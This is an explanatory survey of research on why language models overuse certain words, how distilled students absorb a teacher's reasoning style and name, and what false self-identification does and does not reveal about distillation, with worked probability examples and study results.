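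Some departures from human style seem to begin before post-training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested diverged significantly from human style, on 15 to 23 of 24 features. One was Pythia-410M, a small base model whose training text dates from 2020 or earlier, so it cannot have learned its habits from ChatGPT. The study included four models in both base and post-trained versions. Average divergence was larger after post-training in three and slightly smaller in the fourth.

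Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, is the leading explanation for why models overuse words like "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024) measured how predictable abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human-written ones to the post-trained version (0.886 against 1.051 on an entropy scale, where lower is more predictable), but slightly less predictable to the base model (1.633 against 1.616). Something in post-training had moved Llama's predictions closer to ChatGPT's writing. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have grown wary of "delve" in an opening sentence.

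In a 2025 study, Juzek and Ward removed the best-known AI words, including "delve", and built 30 pairs of abstracts matched in length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the less well-known words that Llama Instruct overuses, and the other had few. Participants, mostly from Africa, preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, though the researchers had excluded nearly half the participants for failing attention checks or answering too fast.

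Such a weak preference can still have a large effect. In the standard mathematical model of preference training, each answer has a score $r$, and a rater chooses answer A over answer B with odds of $e^{r_A-r_B}$. Training to the optimum multiplies the model's probability of A relative to B by

$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point, with smaller values allowing more movement. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 give a score difference of 0.096. With $\beta=0.1$, the model becomes 2.6 times as likely to write the preferred version relative to the other, and with $\beta=0.03$ it becomes about 25 times as likely. Raters could therefore cause heavy overuse of a word without noticing that they liked it.

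Models may have acquired the em dash differently. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests that they got it from edited prose, from training that rewards clearly separated ideas, or from both. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces it to training text full of markdown, the simple code for headings and lists, and argues that post-training can strengthen or suppress the habit. In its test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the post-trained version produced none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, because even if both versions used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty.

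Comparing base and post-trained models also doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning. If another model wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the words could have come from that model. Sun and colleagues' experiments show how easily this happens. A habit that began with one company's raters could therefore reach another company's model through text alone, even if the second company never asked anyone which words they preferred.

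### Reasoning style in students of DeepSeek-R1

Later work on reasoning traces overturned part of Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion by showing that imitation can improve more than style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, raised the base version of the same model from 16.8% to 61.2% with only 920 traces.

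These students started from much stronger models than LLaMA, and their training data included the reasoning steps as well as the answers. They were also tested on problems similar to those they trained on, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works in that case. The newer results do not show that a few thousand examples can give a student its teacher's broad factual knowledge.

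The students picked up R1's phrasing as well as its skill. Hu and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in the traces of both R1 and its student, but rare in those of the base model. They were also almost absent from the traces of a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, so the student probably did not adopt them simply because it got better at mathematics. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a way to check individual sentences by calculating how likely the teacher and the untrained student were to write each one in context. A sentence is probably inherited if the teacher was likely to write it and the untrained student was not.

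Two studies tested whether these phrases help the student reason. When Hu and colleagues prevented their student from producing them, its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on an easier test. In one case the student expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead. Li and colleagues altered the traces before training. They used 4,618 traces from QwQ, another reasoning model, and averaged the students' scores over four mathematics tests.

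| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All "wait"-type keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |

A student that never saw the keywords did almost as well as one that saw them. Hu and colleagues' student lost more because it had already learned to use those words when changing direction. The sequence of trying an approach, checking it and going back seems to be what matters, and the words are of little use unless that sequence is coherent. The student trained on traces missing two-thirds of their steps used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model, yet scored lower.

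In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, imitate the structure of R1's traces, with explicit instructions to use phrases like "Wait" and "Let me double-check". Students trained on these imitations performed nearly as well as students trained on R1's own traces, and sometimes equally well. Even students trained on traces written to reach wrong answers did better than the original models. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning a procedure that the student already has the knowledge to carry out. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), wrong traces can also help because many of their individual steps are still correct.

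Students can also copy the procedure without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems. Teachers wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. Distilled students learned to write at length, but this relationship broke down in them. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that some small students of R1 kept repeating and reconsidering their work and never gave an answer.

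Ordinary chat data can change a student's reasoning too. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes Qwen models trained on a small Llama model's answers to the Alpaca prompts. Afterward they stopped formatting their mathematics as they had before, and they did worse on hard problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference. Some Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both much stronger, so a weak teacher cannot be the only cause. The authors think the students had adopted a style in which they reason poorly. A small amount of further training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance, which suggests that the student still had its mathematical ability but the new style kept it from using it fully.

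## Which models give another model's name, and how often

Researchers measure identity claims, a model's statements of its own name or maker, by asking questions such as "Who are you?" many times and counting the wrong answers. Most models almost always give the right name, though many of these occasionally give a wrong one, and a few models give another model's name most of the time. Published estimates of the share of models that misidentify themselves range from about a quarter to about 60%, largely because researchers asked different numbers of questions and counted different things as mistakes.

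### What can spoil the measurement

The worst problem is that a hidden system prompt can override whatever name a model learned in training. In *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, a Polish guide to recognising unlabelled models, Świstak (2026) used a one-line system prompt to tell models to introduce themselves as "super-llm", made by the author's blog. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both did so.

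Hosting services sometimes add lines like this themselves. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, added a default system message so that models would name themselves correctly, according to Liang (2025) in *The Identity Crisis*. Requests sent directly to the developer can also contain text that the tester didn't write. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, found that OpenAI's own interface inserts the current date into every request to its recent models, although a date doesn't tell a model its name.

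Testers can detect such additions from the token count the service reports. The message "hi" should use about ten tokens at most, including the chat format's markers, so a much higher count means someone has inserted text.

A request may also reach a different model from the one advertised. Świstak mentions news from September 2026 that some Chinese providers had been passing users' requests to Anthropic's models without the users or Anthropic knowing. If a supposedly Chinese model had called itself Claude in that situation, it would have been correct.

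Finally, researchers need a way to pick out the names models give in thousands of answers. A simple search for model names could count "I am not ChatGPT" as a claim to be ChatGPT. A language model can extract the name instead, but the count then depends on that model's judgement. Some answers are hard for either method. In Świstak's test, Microsoft's WizardLM-2 called itself LLaMA, then wrote both sides of an imaginary conversation and ended up calling itself Claude.

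### A survey of 190 models in eight languages

The largest survey, from August 2026, tested 190 models. Of the 238 models it considered on OpenRouter, it kept the 180 that at least one host served without adding text. The author ran the other 10 directly. Each model received eight short prompts, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself.", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, with no system prompt. Each model answered every prompt five times in each language, with some randomness in its choice of words, which gave 320 answers per model and about 60,000 in all. GPT-4o mini extracted the name or maker from each answer. An answer counted as wrong if the name did not match the model's official family, so a Claude model that gave the wrong version of Claude still passed.

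About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, or at most three out of 320. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name. Since half the models were below 1%, the other half must have averaged about 15%, and some were far above that.

Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models also gave wrong names. One OpenAI model, asked in French what to call it, replied "Google Assistant". A Claude model answered in Chinese that it was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Google model answered in Japanese that it was GPT-4o.

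Error rates varied widely by language. They were lowest in English and highest in Japanese overall, but the pattern differed between models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models had high error rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but made no errors in Chinese. A survey in only one language could therefore miss a model's errors entirely.

The survey also measured how consistently each model gave the same wrong name. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but it used more than a dozen different names, and the most common accounted for less than half of its mistakes. It seems to have no settled identity. When three models from the Chinese company Moonshot (Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5) gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. The Instruct versions of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, were similarly consistent in naming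 ChatGPT. A consistent wrong name suggests that the model learned it in training, though distillation is only one way this can happen.

To compare hosts, the author repeated the test on two Claude models through several services. Error rates were about the same on Anthropic's own service, OpenRouter's connection to it and Amazon's cloud. On Google's cloud, the rate was significantly higher for Opus 4.8 and slightly lower for Sonnet 4.6, though the Sonnet difference could easily be chance. So the host may affect the error rate even when token counts show no added text.

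### Leading questions

Unlike "Who are you?", the question "Are you Claude?" supplies a name and invites agreement. A separate part of the August survey asked the models, in English and Chinese, about ten real assistants in this way, leaving out the model's own family, and about three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. No model can have learned from its training data that it is Meridian-4, so a "yes" to that name measures the general tendency to agree.

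The useful quantity is therefore the difference

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{real name}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{invented name}).$$

If a hypothetical model said yes to "Are you Qwen?" 12% of the time and to the same question with invented names 9% of the time, only 3 of the 12 percentage points would be specific to Qwen. Someone who asked only about Qwen and posted a screenshot of the "yes" would miss this.

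Models accepted Qwen as their name more often than any other real name, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. ChatGPT and Claude were the most common answers to open questions, so a model may accept a name that it wouldn't give on its own.

### Why the headline figures differ

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, collected 56 responses in English and Chinese from each of 102 models. The post gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that identified themselves as a different one at least once. Only 38 (37%) fits its statement that the other 64 always identified themselves correctly. The survey left out 25 more models, including Grok 4 and several from MiniMax, because every available host added hidden text.

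This survey searched for names in reasoning traces as well as answers, so a trace from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale containing the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond" would count even if the final answer never mentioned ChatGPT. That model had the highest rate of wrong names, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 39% and Step 3.5 Flash with 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese. It said ChatGPT when asked for its name and DeepSeek when asked which company had developed it.

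The share of models that are ever wrong depends heavily on how many times the researchers ask. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| How often the model gives a wrong name | Caught in 1 answer | Caught in 56 answers (March) | Caught in 320 answers (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 5% | 27% |
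| 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 24% | 80% |
| 1% of the time | 1% | 43% | 96% |
| 10% of the time | 10% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A model that is wrong once in 200 answers would probably pass the March survey and fail the August one. Mistakes also cluster in certain languages and prompts, so the variety of questions matters as well as their number. The August survey used six more languages. The rise from 37% to about 60% is therefore not evidence that models got worse between March and August.

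Older figures are even harder to compare. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models up to 77 questions each and reported that seven (25.93%) showed "identity confusion". They stopped testing a model at its first mistake, so their result identifies the models that made a mistake, but not how often each did. They also looked for six kinds of mistake, some much broader than a wrong name. For example, a vague description of the model's purpose could count, as could a claim to an ability it lacked. The most common mistake was naming the wrong creator (63% of cases), and almost no models called themselves by another model's name.

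The researchers suspected that developers had already fixed the most embarrassing answers. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had drawn criticism after it appeared to say that OpenAI developed it. By the time of the test, it answered every identity question with the same prepared introduction, which gave its own name and iFlytek's. A few prepared answers can be enough for a model to pass a survey like this.

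*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for January 2026, but counts a model only if it named a different developer. Of the 41 models, 11 (26.8%) did. Some named more than one developer, so the counts in the table add up to more than 11.

| Developer named | Number of models | Who really made them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | Allen Institute for AI, Arcee, ByteDance, Morph, StepFun |
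| DeepSeek | 4 | Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun, TNG |
| Anthropic | 4 | Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral, Prime Intellect |
| Others | 2 | Baidu (named "OpenCore AI"), ByteDance (named "Alibaba Cloud") |

Several developers appear in more than one row. StepFun's model named OpenAI in some answers and DeepSeek in others, depending on how the researchers phrased the request, so a single answer would have been misleading. The 25.93% and 26.8% figures come from different tests on different sets of models, so their similarity is a coincidence and does not show that the problem stayed constant for two years.

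All four headline figures measure whether a model *ever* gives a wrong identity. A model's error rate is more informative about what it *usually* calls itself, and this rate differs sharply between models. The median model in August was wrong at most three times in 320, while Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in nearly nine answers out of ten.

### Models know their family but not their version

Models are much worse at giving their version numbers, which these surveys mostly leave out. When Świstak asked Gemini 3.8 Flash what it was, without a system prompt, it answered that it was Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b said that it ran on GPT-4. Both answers name the right company, so the August survey would not count either as a wrong identity.

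Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models in December 2026, "Which AI model do you think you are?" There was no system prompt, and the models could give several guesses with a probability for each. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). In an ordinary chat, the system prompt supplies these details, so users rarely see the problem.

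The models also estimated their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test themselves, but their answers barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their knowledge ended and assuming that they must have been released after that date.

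Variengien calls these quick results, and suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from what its pretraining text says about earlier models than from its own behaviour. *Know Thyself?* (2025) offers some support for this. It tested whether models could recognise text they had written, and found that they could generally identify the family they belonged to but still attributed most texts to GPT or Claude. Their reasoning traces often linked those two families with advanced models and high-quality writing. If a model also guesses when asked its own name, the same association could lead it to say ChatGPT or Claude even if neither was its teacher.

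## How a student comes to use its teacher's name

A student can pick up its teacher's name in three ways. The teacher's answers may contain the name, and the student learns to repeat it like any other phrase. The student may have learned in pretraining that an AI assistant is probably ChatGPT, and give that name for lack of another. Or it may have learned from web text how each model writes, so that training it to write like Claude also makes it more likely to call itself Claude, even if no training answer mentions Claude.

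### Names in the data and names by default

Users sometimes ask ChatGPT who made it, so a dataset of its conversations can contain the reply "OpenAI". Developers can fairly easily keep a student from learning this reply by searching the data for the teacher's name and deleting or replacing it.

Deleting the teacher's name doesn't give the student its own name. When asked its name, a model with no training on its identity can only draw on the assistants in its pretraining text. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, the August 2026 survey of 190 models, explains many early mistakes this way. For a while after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would name OpenAI as its maker. As other assistants appeared in web text, the default became more varied and began to depend on context. For example, an assistant that writes in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek, which may be why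 some Claude models give that name only in Chinese.

*Know Thyself?* shows how strong such expectations can be. When ten models had to choose from a list of ten which one had written a 500-word passage, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the passages. The ten models were right about one time in ten, no better than chance.

### From a style to a name

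Bayes' rule shows how a style can point to a name that the text never mentions:

$$P(\text{name}\mid\text{style})=\frac{P(\text{style}\mid\text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{\sum_{n}P(\text{style}\mid n)\,P(n)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT wrote 80% of the assistant answers in a model's pretraining text, Claude wrote 5% and other assistants wrote the rest, and that a certain style is common in Claude's answers but rare in the other assistants' answers.

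| Assistant | Share of all assistant answers | Share of its own answers in this style | Product | Probability, given the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 2% | 0.016 | 30.8% |
| Claude | 5% | 60% | 0.030 | 57.7% |
| Others | 15% | 4% | 0.006 | 11.5% |

The style raises the probability of Claude from 5% to 57.7%. If all the assistants had used the style equally often, the probabilities would have stayed at 80%, 5% and 15%. A teacher whose style never appeared in the student's pretraining text, or never appeared near a name, should therefore pass on its name less easily.

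Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation explicitly. It strengthens the internal features that make Claude-like text more likely. If pretraining linked those features to the name "Claude", the name becomes more likely too.

*Know Thyself?* seems to count against this explanation, because a model that can't tell who wrote a passage should not be able to connect the passage's style to a name. But models do somewhat better when they only have to name the family. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models were usually poor at recognising other companies' models but had moderate success with GPT. A student also trains on many answers, so weak clues add up. If each answer is only 1.005 times as likely to come from Claude as from ChatGPT, a thousand independent answers multiply the odds by $1.005^{1000}\approx 147$. In the invented example, that would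 turn odds of 16 to 1 against Claude into about 9 to 1 in its favour. Real answers from one teacher share habits, so they are not independent and the true gain would be smaller.

### An experiment with every name removed

An experiment from July 2026 tested whether a student could learn its teacher's name from answers that never mention it. The author took everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset of requests and answers written by people, and left out the category in which the writers had played a chatbot. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the same requests. The original human answers served as a control.

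The author used an automatic search to remove every row whose request or answer named a model or a laboratory or otherwise referred to AI, about 1.2% of the total, and kept the first 1,000 remaining rows for each dataset. The fine-tuning was light and used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One pass through 1,000 answers in batches of 64 takes only 16 updates.

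Finally, the author asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1 mini judged which model family, if any, the student claimed to belong to. The table shows the results for the base model OLMo-3-32B.

| Teacher | Name counted | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
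| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

One of the questions was "who do you work for lol". The student named OpenAI in seven of eight replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Sonnet 4's. Training on answers from Gemini, DeepSeek or GPT-5.5 had little effect on the name it gave.

The human control matters most for the GPT result. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised GPT claims by 45 points, but training on human answers raised them by 20, so only the other 25 points can come from GPT-4o's answers in particular. After training on human answers, the student named a model more often (62.5% of answers, up from 50.0%), and GPT's share of those names grew from 51.1% to 72.7%. This training probably made the base model behave more like an assistant and so give its default name more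 often.

OLMo's default name may not come only from web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on this family of models, describes a late stage of pretraining that included instruction data. Some of these were examples that the developers of an earlier collection had filtered out of its final version. The mix also contained reasoning traces by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The "base" model may therefore have already trained on answers that named ChatGPT.

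### How strong the result is

Each percentage in the table rests on 176 answers, eight to each of 22 questions. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points for a figure near 50% and about 10 points for the difference between two such figures. But repeated answers to one question tend to agree. If all eight always agreed, there would be only 22 independent observations, and the margin on a single figure would be about 21 points. The rise of 50 points in Claude claims is too large for sampling error to explain even then, but the 25 points for GPT-4o are less certain. The author also trained each student only once, so the results do not show how much a second run would differ.

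A follow-up in August 2026, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, repeated the experiment with three students and three teachers. Its results for the nine combinations correlated with the original ones at 0.825. On average, students claimed a teacher's name 17.1 points more often after training on its answers than in the human control. In one case, GPT-4o's answers instead made a Qwen base model 25 points less likely to call itself GPT, which the follow-up does not explain.

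It also found a problem with the human control. Training on people's answers made two students, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1, much less likely to give their own names, and training on models' answers had a smaller effect. Part of the gap between the human control and training on models' answers can therefore come from the student keeping its old name. When GPT-4o teaches GPT-OSS, the old name and the teacher's name are the same, so the comparison can't show whether the student kept its own name or took its teacher's.

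### What the student learned in pretraining

If the link between style and name comes from pretraining, it should be stronger in models that saw more text from other assistants. The July experiment found this pattern across nine base models. GPT-4o's answers made every model significantly more likely to claim to be GPT, except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Claude's answers had a significant effect only in newer models, and Gemini's only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which are among the most recent. Size also seemed to matter, since the larger OLMo and Qwen models picked up more from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 than the smaller versions. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the trend supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

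The author also counted model names in several pretraining collections. OLMo 3's contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of about 950 to 1. Older collections contain a much narrower range of model names. The counts are a rough guide to what a model will call itself. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-3-32B claimed to be GPT only about six times as often as it claimed to be DeepSeek. Some names are also ambiguous, since "Claude" can be a painter and "Gemini" a constellation. A model can't learn an assistant's style from mentions of its name unless some of the assistant's writing appears with them. One page in an earlier collection has both. There, someone asks Claude why a ChatGPT user might be interested in it, and a long reply follows, labeled with Claude's name.

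Newer teachers generally passed on their names less than older ones from the same company, presumably because their writing was less like the style linked to the name in pretraining text. GPT-5.5 had much less effect on OLMo than GPT-4o did, though Sonnet 5 had as much as Sonnet 4. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether models could identify which model wrote a text. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the writer was released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later.

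Students also tended to name older, better-known versions than the one that had taught them. For example, a large Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that students recalled the name from pretraining rather than learning it from answers the filter missed, but it isn't decisive, because teachers often misstate their own version too.

Post-training makes the effect less predictable. Among ten models that were already assistants, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and the only change in GPT-OSS was that it became more likely to call itself GPT. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The Qwen model called itself Claude in 0.6% of answers at first, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's. Two other models, a smaller Qwen and a Gemma, changed much less when they started as assistants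 than when they started as base models, which suggests that training on their own names had partly protected them.

That protection can weaken even when the new training data has nothing to do with identity. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Most of them became less likely to name their true developer and described themselves in more varied ways. A student may therefore lose its own name for a different reason than it adopts a particular new one.

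### Style or writer

The July experiment tested whether a teacher's style leads students to use its name, using the three assistants that Sonnet 4's answers had affected most. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote those answers in "caveman" style and removed the formatting, so that a list of places in Brazil became "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." Training on the rewritten answers had almost no effect on the names two of the models gave. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the original answers had raised claims to be Claude by 66 points and the caveman version still raised them by 28, so something besides the surface of the text must have mattered for that model.

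The August follow-up tried to separate a text's style from the model that wrote it. It had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the requests while imitating one another. The instructions named the model to imitate in half the runs and gave three unlabelled examples of its answers in the other half. This produced 36 students. A classifier scored how closely each text resembled the imitated model's answers. It could tell the three teachers' normal answers apart 82.1% of the time.

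Imitation moved the teachers' answers 13.7 points towards the imitated model on the classifier's scale, and the students' own writing moved 10.6 points. But the students' claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). Their claims to be the model that had written the answers stayed 17.7 points above the human control. A student trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude would write somewhat more like Claude, but usually wouldn't be more likely to call itself Claude.

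DeepSeek-V3.1 was again a partial exception. When Gemini's instructions named Claude as the model to imitate, DeepSeek's identity claims shifted 28.4 points from Gemini towards Claude. The unlabelled examples changed DeepSeek's writing more but shifted its identity claims less, by 15.9 points.

This makes the caveman test harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten Claude's answers, changing both their style and their writer. But the August result does not show that style is irrelevant, because the imitations were incomplete. The classifier still matched the students' writing best to the actual writer in 35 of the 36 cases. Subtler habits may have survived the imitation and led the students to use the name, but the follow-up did not identify any.

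Whatever the signal is, it can pass between models from different companies. By contrast, Anthropic found that traits transfer through number sequences only when the teacher and student share the same starting model.

### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more general account that could explain these results. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call such a character a persona. In its formal version, *The persona selection model* treats every training example as evidence about which persona is speaking. For prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, this can be written as

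$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{persona})\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{persona}).$$

This account applies Bayes' rule to whole characters instead of names. It predicts that training a model on a narrow habit will bring out other traits of the kind of character that has the habit. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating, for example, that the United States had 38 states. They also cite studies of models' internal activity, which found that assistants reuse representations of character traits formed in pretraining.

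On this account, if a student has learned about Claude from the web, training on a thousand Claude-like answers gives it evidence that the Assistant is Claude. Pythia had no such character to select. An assistant trained heavily on its own name starts with strong evidence against being anyone else.

The August follow-up fits the account by Marks and colleagues less well. If a student's character depended only on how closely the writing matched, students of a Gemini model imitating Claude should have become at least slightly more likely to call themselves Claude. But Marks and colleagues do not claim that a model settles on one coherent character or that the persona explains all its behavior. This makes their account more plausible but harder to test, because a student can mix traits from several characters without contradicting it.

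### The name without the opinions

A student that calls itself Claude does not necessarily adopt Claude's views. The July experiment tested this on Qwen3.5-397B with 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and five answers to each. A judge classified every answer as asserting the Chinese government's position, criticising it, presenting both sides or refusing. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the government's position, while the Qwen model did so significantly more often, even after training on Claude's answers. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while both teachers hedged in all five of theirs.

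The test is small. The Qwen model called itself Claude in only 40.3% of its answers about identity, so it may often not have been answering as Claude. The training data consisted of everyday requests and gave the model little evidence about Claude's views on Taiwan, whereas its earlier post-training had probably covered such topics directly.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, another study from July 2026, changed models' names by adding a line to the system prompt, without any training. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on restricted topics when it had no assigned name, and to 85% when it was named Claude in the prompt. Describing its developer as a Western laboratory had a similar effect (62% to 81%), so the name may have worked mainly by implying where the model came from. An older Qwen model gave no uncensored answers under any name.

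The name also changed how GLM wrote, which suggests that it had learned a link between Claude's name and Claude's style. In a set of tests meant to elicit lies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers. GLM used them in 12% of its answers with no assigned name and in 42% when named Claude. But GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers when named Claude, against 1% for the real Claude, so the style it had learned partly exaggerated Claude's.

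## Whether a false name shows that a model was distilled

Some models that falsely call themselves Claude or ChatGPT were trained on that assistant's answers, but the name alone is weak evidence of this. A model can also learn a rival's name from the web or receive it in a hidden system prompt. A model that was distilled from a rival may not give a false name, because its developer can delete the rival's name from the data before training.

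### DeepSeek-V3 as ChatGPT

On 27 December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that DeepSeek-V3 had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*, which reproduced Beyer's post, concluded that the model had probably been trained on text from ChatGPT. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how the text got into the training data.

DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data points to web contamination, but OpenAI alleges deliberate distillation. Just Security reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Both accounts could be true. Either would explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT, so the false name isn't evidence for one over the other.

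Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows what a name can contribute:

$$\frac{P(\text{distilled}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{not distilled}\mid\text{name})}=\frac{P(\text{distilled})}{P(\text{not distilled})}\times\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{distilled})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{not distilled})}.$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer distilled Claude, and that 30% of models distilled from Claude call themselves Claude, compared with 10% of other models. The chance that the developer distilled Claude rises to 43% if its model calls itself Claude, and falls only to 16% if it doesn't. The first three numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, because developers rarely disclose whose outputs they trained on.

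### Claude as Qwen or DeepSeek

Models from American companies also give Chinese models' names. In the 2026 surveys, one Claude model asked in Chinese identified itself as Qwen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Neowin mentions an older case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, also asked in Chinese, identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

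A wrong name does not prove that a model was distilled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has identified itself as a model from OpenAI and as one from DeepSeek, but no other evidence suggests that it was trained on either company's outputs. A simpler explanation is that Chinese web text often links assistants with those names. *Who do LLMs self identify as* accepts that a consistent wrong name, such as Kimi's use of "Claude", supports the distillation explanation, but lists Claude's own mistakes as curious exceptions. Anyone who treats Kimi's answers as proof needs to explain why Claude's are not.

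If a model gives the same false name in several languages, that could be a reason to think it was distilled. A developer that distils Claude for coding would probably collect many English answers, so the resulting model should call itself Claude in English too. A false name that appears in only one language is more likely to come from web text in that language, although a developer that collected answers only in that language could produce the same pattern.

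### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 as Claude

In June and July 2026, users reported that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had introduced themselves as Claude. The July study that renamed models through the system prompt first left the system prompt empty and asked seven models who they were. GLM gave its own name in all ten answers. On 17 July, two days after its release, K3 called itself Kimi six times and Claude four times. None of the other models gave a wrong name.

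Ten answers give only a rough estimate of K3's rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%. But the rate had clearly changed by 20 July, when K3 answered "Kimi" all ten times. That would happen only 0.6% of the time if it still had a 40% chance of answering "Claude". The researchers suspect that Moonshot had made a fix on its servers. A one-line system prompt could have corrected the name without altering the model, so the correct answers on 20 July are not evidence that K3's training data was free of Claude's text.

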